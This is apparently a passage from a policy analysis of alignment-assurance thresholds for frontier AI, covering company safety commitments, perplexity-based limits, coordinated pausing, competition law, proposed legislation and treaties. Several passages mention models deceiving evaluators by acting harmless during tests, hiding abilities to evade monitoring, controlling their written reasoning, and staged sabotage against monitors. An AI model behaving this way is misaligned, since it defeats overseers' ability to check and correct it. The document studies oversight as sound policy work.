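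For alignment, even full access to a rival's records might not be enough. An outsider can confirm that a company monitors its agents, but experts may disagree about whether the monitoring would catch a deceptive system. OpenAI's condition has the same difficulty. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would satisfy OpenAI's misalignment requirements. If OpenAI's standard is unclear, nobody can say with confidence that a rival's safeguards are comparable to it.

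The more competitors there are, the less likely it is that all of them are careful, and one careless company can release all the others from their promise to wait. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of having strong safety measures that Anthropic can verify. The chance that all of them do is then 81 per cent with two rivals, 66 per cent with four and 43 per cent with eight.

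A conditional threshold also shifts the pressure Karnofsky describes onto Anthropic's judgment of its rivals. Anthropic can avoid a delay by finding that a rival is close behind or careless, without having to judge its own model to be below the threshold. The finding about a rival is easier to reach, because outsiders can't readily disprove it and the rival is unlikely to open its records to do so.

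An independent evaluator with access to several companies could reduce this problem by confirming to each that the others were meeting the condition, without revealing their secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's appendix, the company makes the judgement itself and doesn't have to accept an evaluator's finding about its rivals.

### Whether a lead is ever long enough

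Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead is the closest any company comes to using its lead for worst-case assurance. The promise ends when the lead stops being significant, so Anthropic would lose some of its lead but never all of it. This answers the objection that waiting lets rivals take the lead. However, the policy doesn't define "significant lead" or "soon".

Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI. If "soon" means within six months, the promise never takes effect, because OpenAI will have a similar model by then, but it does take effect if "soon" means within one month. If Anthropic then counts any lead of more than a month as significant, it can delay for two months, which is enough for a short piece of assurance work but not for a nine-month task.

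The standards of evidence make a delay even less likely. The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends once the company stops believing it has a significant lead. A developer can't easily get clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models. For example, while Anthropic was keeping its Model 2 in-house, a rival that looked only at Anthropic's products would have underestimated the company.

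A company's view of competition also affects what it counts as a significant lead. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin about Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will want a wide margin before it risks any of its lead. Leads among American developers are only a few months, so the commitment will probably apply rarely, if ever. It would matter more if one company suddenly moved a year ahead, or if a common threshold bound the other American companies, so that only the longer lead over China counted.

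### Whether standards sink to the rivals' level

A developer that compares itself with its rivals may gradually accept weaker protections. Suppose that protections could be scored out of 100, that OpenAI is at 80 and that a rival releases a dangerous system at 40. If OpenAI's other conditions are met, its clause would let it fall to 41. The fall stops there, because two companies can't keep undercutting each other if each must be more protective than the other. But if a third developer releases a system at 10, both could fall to just above 10, so the least careful developer sets the floor for everyone with such a clause.

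The more burdensome a protection is, the more tempted a company will be to use the clause. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing power. A rival that doesn't monitor its agents can spend that computing power on research. The main safeguard here is OpenAI's promise not to raise the overall risk, but several companies could each make a small change that seemed harmless and together raise the risk a good deal.

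Anthropic's rules are less likely to cause a gradual fall in the threshold. The company must match careful competitors only when all of them can make a strong safety argument. If one rival's argument is weak, it doesn't become the new standard, but Anthropic no longer has any duty to delay.

The rule on better protections can only raise the standard. GovAI's analysts value it because it supports a race to the top, and they encourage other companies to adopt it. The rule could cover even expensive protections, because it depends on whether Anthropic could adopt them at about the same cost as the competitor did. If Google spent a year developing a reliable test for hidden aims, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it. But Anthropic could keep building more capable models in the meantime, so it might adopt the test only after it had built the systems that most needed it.

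One critic of Karnofsky's argument rejects the comparison with rivals because whether a developer is careful depends on what it does, so a careful developer that abandons its restrictions to keep up with a careless one is no longer careful. This objection is strong against a developer that matches a careless rival in everything, but weaker against one that keeps the same pace and still monitors its agents better, since that developer is more careful than its rival even if it isn't careful enough.

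### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word as well as lowering its standard. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects the evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. In an earlier discussion, a critic wrote that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy.

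People also acted on this understanding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. If he is right, the old policy may have weakened the case for a common threshold by making one company's own threshold look sufficient.

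Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always had an escape clause and that the company had always said it could revise the text. Hubinger says he meant that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was a binding promise, but he had never thought of it that way. He also objects to treating any loosening as dishonourable. Drake Thomas, another employee, calls the new version an improvement but concedes that the early text and many colleagues' statements suggested a much firmer commitment. He thinks this showed poor judgement and deserves criticism.

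The old policy's escape clause is only a partial defence of the new policy, which goes further. The clause applied when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross one first, even if that adds more than a small amount of risk. Still, few of the critics he discusses wanted Anthropic to keep the old promise just because it had made one. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company to account for having made the promise.

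GovAI's analysts are more sympathetic but reach a similar conclusion. They see three choices for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because a company that has to use an escape clause is tempted to claim that its marginal risk is small. The new policy still lets Anthropic rely on marginal risk, so that temptation remains, but the company now has to publish its reasoning. The analysts also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

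Chris Painter of METR fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold provides such a moment, even if it is set slightly too high or too low. This matters especially for alignment, where the evidence may weaken a little with each new model as models get better at recognising tests.

The dispute also affects whether a conditional threshold can work. A developer's promise to wait if its rivals wait influences them only if they believe it, and Anthropic has shown that it will rewrite a promise it comes to regard as a mistake. Habryka and Mowshowitz now treat the new commitments as statements of intent, and a rival could reasonably do the same. When Calvin repeated the complaint in October 2026 that the policy had abandoned unilateral commitments, Amodei answered by listing real sacrifices Anthropic had made, including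 delaying Mythos. Mowshowitz finds hope in such actions, because he trusts a company that takes a stand today much more than one that promises to take it later, as a developer with a conditional threshold does.

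## Thresholds set in common by agreement or law

A conditional threshold depends on each developer to judge its rivals and keep its own promise. A common threshold makes all of them wait at the same capability level, so the main objection to an early threshold seems to disappear. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, make this argument in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay. They write that shared standards let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

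The objection disappears completely only if everyone waits the same length of time. Suppose a leader reaches the threshold three months before its rival. If the leader then needs nine months to produce worst-case assurance and the rival needs four, the rival resumes two months before the leader. Developers would still compete to satisfy the assessors soonest, which would be healthy if it led them to do better safety research but harmful if it led them to find lenient assessors.

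A common threshold also needs a measure of capability that works across companies, a shared standard of proof, a way to check compliance, and a penalty for going ahead without meeting the threshold.

### Measuring capability across companies

Regulators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They can calculate this from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, but it is a poor guide to what a system can do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and often far less. These include models that advanced the frontier.

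On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure closer to capability. He wants developers to agree on limits based on "perplexity" and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they are better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the piece of text that actually comes next at position *i*, its loss over *N* pieces is

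*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*.

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, and lower values mean better predictions. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and he expects new ones between 0.68 and 0.70. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

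Anthropic replied twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The largest is that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index.

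| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade such a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as strong. A company that can't do more pre-training may instead do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen measure could therefore make the alignment problem worse.

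It is also not yet possible to compare two companies' loss figures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies split text into tokens differently. An outside evaluator could partly solve this by giving every model the same unpublished text and dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes. But a model trained on many similar documents would still do better on that text without being more capable in general.

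Kaplan would track three things in addition to loss: the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring how well the model can evade monitoring is the most useful for alignment assurance, because a developer can claim that a system is incapable of serious sabotage only while that ability is low. But if a model hid this ability, tests would show it crossing the threshold later than it actually did.

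### Why proof of alignment is harder to agree on

A compute limit needs no separate standard of proof, because a training run is either above it or below it. Security is harder to define, but an assessor can hire skilled attackers to try to steal a model. If they fail, the company has passed a test against opponents who did their best to win. With worst-case alignment assurance, the possible opponent is the system being tested, and it may act harmless during the test instead of trying to win.

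Two companies might each report that their monitors caught 95 per cent of staged sabotage, but the figures would mean little if one company used much weaker saboteurs than the other. An evaluator could make their monitoring comparable by staging the same attacks at both, but would still have no common unit for comparing a company that relies on monitoring with one that claims to have examined its model's internal workings and found no hidden aims. Altman and Brockman accept that shared standards must allow for different technical approaches, and that applying them will take some judgement.

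They want the criteria for crossing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. This focus suits worst-case assurance because it doesn't require assuming that the model has good aims. But monitorability is likely to become harder to achieve. Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pre-training can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when told to.

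Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read this reasoning. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) cites Reuters as observing that he doesn't say how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it. If nobody finds such a successor, a strict agreement would keep every developer at the first limit indefinitely, and all would face pressure to accept something weaker.

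Companies can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In Anthropic's automated tests, the misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. A company satisfied with typical-case assurance could take this as a reason to approve larger models. Under a worst-case standard, it would be much weaker evidence because, as Kaplan warns, models are also getting better at recognising tests. If developers agreed to require "strong evidence of alignment" without specifying typical-case or worst-case assurance, they would discover their disagreement only when one of them wanted to proceed.

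The penalty for a violation, multiplied by the chance of detection, has to exceed what a developer gains by going ahead. If a few months' lead is worth $10 billion and the authorities would detect half of all violations, the fine must exceed $20 billion. Few governments would impose a fine that large. The power to halt a training run or withdraw a product is a more believable threat, provided that someone inside the company can see the violation while it is happening.

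### Coordinated pausing and competition law

The most detailed scheme for an agreement between companies dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
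4. The developer, with outside help, contains the model, works out why it failed and adds protections.
5. Work resumes only after the model has reached a stated level of safety.

During the pause, the companies would also restrict access to similar models already in use and publish no related research. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange the pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, give one auditor the authority to stop all of them, or wait for a law that requires them to pause. They think the shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. A contract is weaker, because a company could pay the penalty and carry on.

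This scheme sets a shared threshold, but a late one, because nothing happens until a test reveals a dangerous capability. Alaga and Schuett want the bar for failure to be very high because a pause is so intrusive. They say the scheme could in principle use alignment tests but do not work out how. To turn it into an early threshold for alignment assurance, the parties would have to change the trigger so that a developer stops on reaching the agreed capability level unless it has worst-case assurance, even if its model has passed every test.

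Because all the companies stop together, a leader that reports a failure keeps most of its lead, which makes honest reporting easier than under a unilateral threshold. But Alaga and Schuett note that if companies use different auditors, a company that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. They also expect the other companies to want to resume work before the company whose model failed does. An auditor that decides when work restarts can prevent this only if the companies trust it with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars.

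Competition law is another obstacle. American and European law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint promise not to train better models looks a lot like such an agreement. A safety motive doesn't necessarily make the agreement lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The legal risk comes from the agreement, so a developer may still pause after seeing a rival pause if it decides independently.

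Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not experts in this area of law, imagine that separate agreements between each company and a third party would avoid the problem. They add that governments have exempted other industries when the public interest was strong enough. One possible route in the United States is the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry. It gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence, but nobody has tested whether a pause for alignment would qualify.

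The two leading American companies disagree about how much legal obstacles to coordination matter. In September Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports Altman's reply that companies need not wait for an exemption or a law to begin giving the public assurance. The two men may have different measures in mind. Companies can probably admit auditors, publish test methods and write their own safety cases without much legal risk. A common threshold requires all of them to promise to stop at a particular level, which carries much more.

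### What existing law and the White House accord require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It doesn't require them to prove that a system is safe before they train or use it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute from later fine-tuning, so if McCandlish's figures are right, some of the most capable models may fall outside it.

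The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and it lets the European Commission order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act doesn't set a capability level at which a developer needs worst-case alignment assurance, and it does little about a system that an American company uses only for its own research.

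President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Altman says the signatories also agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, and suggests perplexity as a subject for that work. Companies could use the accord to negotiate a common threshold, but it has no legal force, so the government couldn't use it to stop a company that went ahead without meeting the threshold.

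The American president's emergency powers over the economy are a weak basis for a threshold. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, no existing statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on capability. The two laws most likely to be used are the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court has held by six votes to three that the second does not authorise peacetime tariffs, partly because no earlier president had used it that way. Nobody has used either law to slow down a technology. A binding American threshold would therefore probably need a new law.

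### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

Amodei's November essay outlines such a law, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for several dangers, including loss of control, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. The law would also require a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one, and would bar companies from going past certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety.

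The OpenAI statement is shorter and leaves more open.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| When a developer must stop | When a model passes a capability threshold and safety has not kept up | At each capability threshold, until it demonstrates sufficient safeguards |
| Who sets the thresholds | A qualified agency, such as CAISI | Developers working together, with society deciding how far to go |
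| How to measure capability | Left to the agency, but not by limits on computing power | Perplexity alongside other evaluations |
| What the evidence covers | Alignment, monitoring, security and tests for specific dangers | Monitorability at the first threshold |
| Who can stop a developer | The regulator | Not specified |
| Fixed waiting period | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | None |
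| Limit on aligned systems | None proposed | Yes, on how far superintelligence may exceed people |

Both proposals take the form of a common assurance threshold, but neither gives a number for it. Amodei's is better suited to addressing misalignment because it would let regulators act while a system was still in internal use.

An agency that can block a model's release is also very different from one that can only test the model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework that made testing by CAISI mandatory before release, because CAISI could not stop a release and developers could go ahead if the testing was unfinished by a deadline. Under such a rule, a shortage of testers could allow a model to be released before its test was complete. Assessing worst-case assurance may take many months, so the law would have to prohibit release until the assessors had finished.

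Amodei's waiting period would delay developers by less than its full length, because they could keep using older models for research. If a new model would multiply the speed of research by *s*, a wait of *T* days sets the company back by *T*(1 − 1/*s*) days. A 90-day wait therefore sets it back 18 days if the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, 45 days if it doubles the speed and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. As intended, the rule slows developers most when AI is accelerating most.

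Another advantage of a fixed wait over a demand for proof is that it changes the order of the companies less, because they all wait equally long. But the wait applies even when a developer already has good evidence, and unless the agency extends it, it ends even when the developer has learned nothing. It gives assessors time but does not require assurance, so it is part of an assurance threshold only if the agency can also block a model.

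According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban avoids arguments about what counts as enough evidence, because no evidence would lift it. Regulators would still need a definition of superintelligence that they can apply before anyone has built it.

### Treaties and control of chips

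*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes the full text of a possible treaty. The institute has long warned about misaligned superintelligence. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

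Under the newer draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and initially form its executive council. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. This would set the threshold very early, because the ban would cover some new models trained with less compute than models already in use, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing AI.

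Governments would enforce the limits by finding and monitoring the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a single cluster of 16 could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Someone who secretly linked several clusters could reach them faster.

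The limits would also weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. It is much harder for inspectors to find out what a few researchers are working on than to count chips.

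The draft uses computing power instead of alignment evidence, so members don't have to agree on that evidence until they want to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues would keep the ban until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. To lift it, the United States and China would have to agree on what "safely" means. Postponing that argument may be an advantage, because the two governments could stop first and researchers would have time to develop better methods before anyone had to apply them.

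Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist, and that it would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry. The two governments have taken only a small step so far. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Reuters and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel lets one side warn the other about an accident, which may build trust, but it doesn't limit what either side may develop.

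Amodei welcomed the channel and wants more coordination with China, along with stricter controls on the chips it can buy. Export controls preserve enough of the American lead to allow a delay, and they give Washington something to offer in a negotiation. But they also work against coordination, because they encourage China to make its own chips in factories that foreigners can't easily monitor, which would make a treaty based on counting chips harder to verify.

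### Countries that stay outside

A treaty between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, they estimate that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The objection that applies to a lone company therefore also applies to any group of countries, though a larger group can wait longer.

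A couple of years would be valuable because it is longer than any single company's lead and would cover all the delays in the earlier three-level example, which came to 15 months. Scher and colleagues would use the time to persuade others to join, by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions. If these failed, members would disrupt dangerous projects, which could cause a serious conflict with a country that refused to stop. A government that doubted the danger of misalignment would be reluctant to take that risk.

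### Whether the leading companies would write the rules for themselves

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that legislation like Amodei's lets established companies write the rules and keep new competitors out. He also complains, in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

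The worry that a common threshold would hurt competition has some basis. If worst-case assurance costs $500 million regardless of company size, that is 1 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and all of it for one that earns $500 million. Established companies can also press for a standard that matches the methods they already use.

An exemption for small companies reduces this burden but weakens the threshold. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for rules that apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a small company could still build a dangerous system on a modest budget, perhaps by copying larger rivals. Reducing the cost of compliance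 would be better. Governments could run the tests themselves and publish the methods, so that newcomers would not have to invent their own. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could also be faster than building a private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier companies.

Amodei also asks for some things that a company seeking only protection would normally oppose. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause. This makes the simplest version of the accusation less convincing, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's preferred standard would be neutral.

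Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer for alignment than for computing power. An official has little discretion in enforcing a compute limit but a great deal in deciding whether a safety argument is strong enough, and could use it to favour a company for political reasons. Published decisions and a right of appeal would help, but they would also add to the delay.

### Weak standards and slow agreement

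When an agreement needs everyone's consent, the least willing member has the most influence. Suppose five developers would accept delays of up to 12, 9, 6, 3 and 1 months. Together they can agree on only one month. If the most reluctant developer stays out, the other four can agree on three months, but they then have a rival that doesn't wait. Anthropic offered to slow down if all its rivals did the same. In June, the blog Tech Trenches called that offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

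Legislators can bind companies without every company's consent, which is a strong reason to prefer a law to an industry agreement. Countries have no comparable authority above them, so a treaty is more likely to settle on a weak standard. Weak terms can still be worth having if they include inspections, because members can raise a standard later more easily than they can set up verification. Scher and colleagues propose building up their treaty in stages for a similar reason. But a weak common threshold could replace stricter rules that some members would have kept, so it matters whether a federal law lets states go further.

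Setting a common threshold by agreement or law takes time. Amodei wrote in June that AI is advancing at a "lightning pace" while legislation moves very slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Pachocki expects that AI could bring fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. If a law takes 18 months to pass and developers reach the chosen capability level in 12, the threshold will take effect at least six months after they reach it, even if legislators meant to set it early.

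The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei proposes that companies set voluntary standards while Congress works on legislation, with embedded evaluators to check them. Legislators could also save time by letting an agency set and change the thresholds instead of settling the technical details first, but the agency would need staff who understood alignment well enough to do this.

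### Whether a national threshold moves the race abroad

An American law would stop OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, from overtaking Anthropic while Anthropic waited. The argument about ceding the frontier would then apply to the United States as a whole, whose lead over China Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months.

A short delay would use up only part of that lead. Suppose American companies build two models a year that would each double the speed of research. Waiting 90 days for each would set them back 45 days per model, or about three months a year. The lead would then last two to four years, even if they never regained any of it and China did not slow down. Requiring full worst-case assurance could use up the whole lead at a single capability level.

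How high a national threshold can be set therefore depends on how long alignment takes. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He still rejects a full pause, partly because of the benefits he expects from AI. On his view, an American law could gain much of the time needed, and an understanding with China would provide more. But Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that very low risk needs many years of slowdown. If they are right, the American lead would run out long before the research was finished. Congress would then face the choice that a single company faces now, between waiting while a rival moves ahead and proceeding without the evidence it had demanded.
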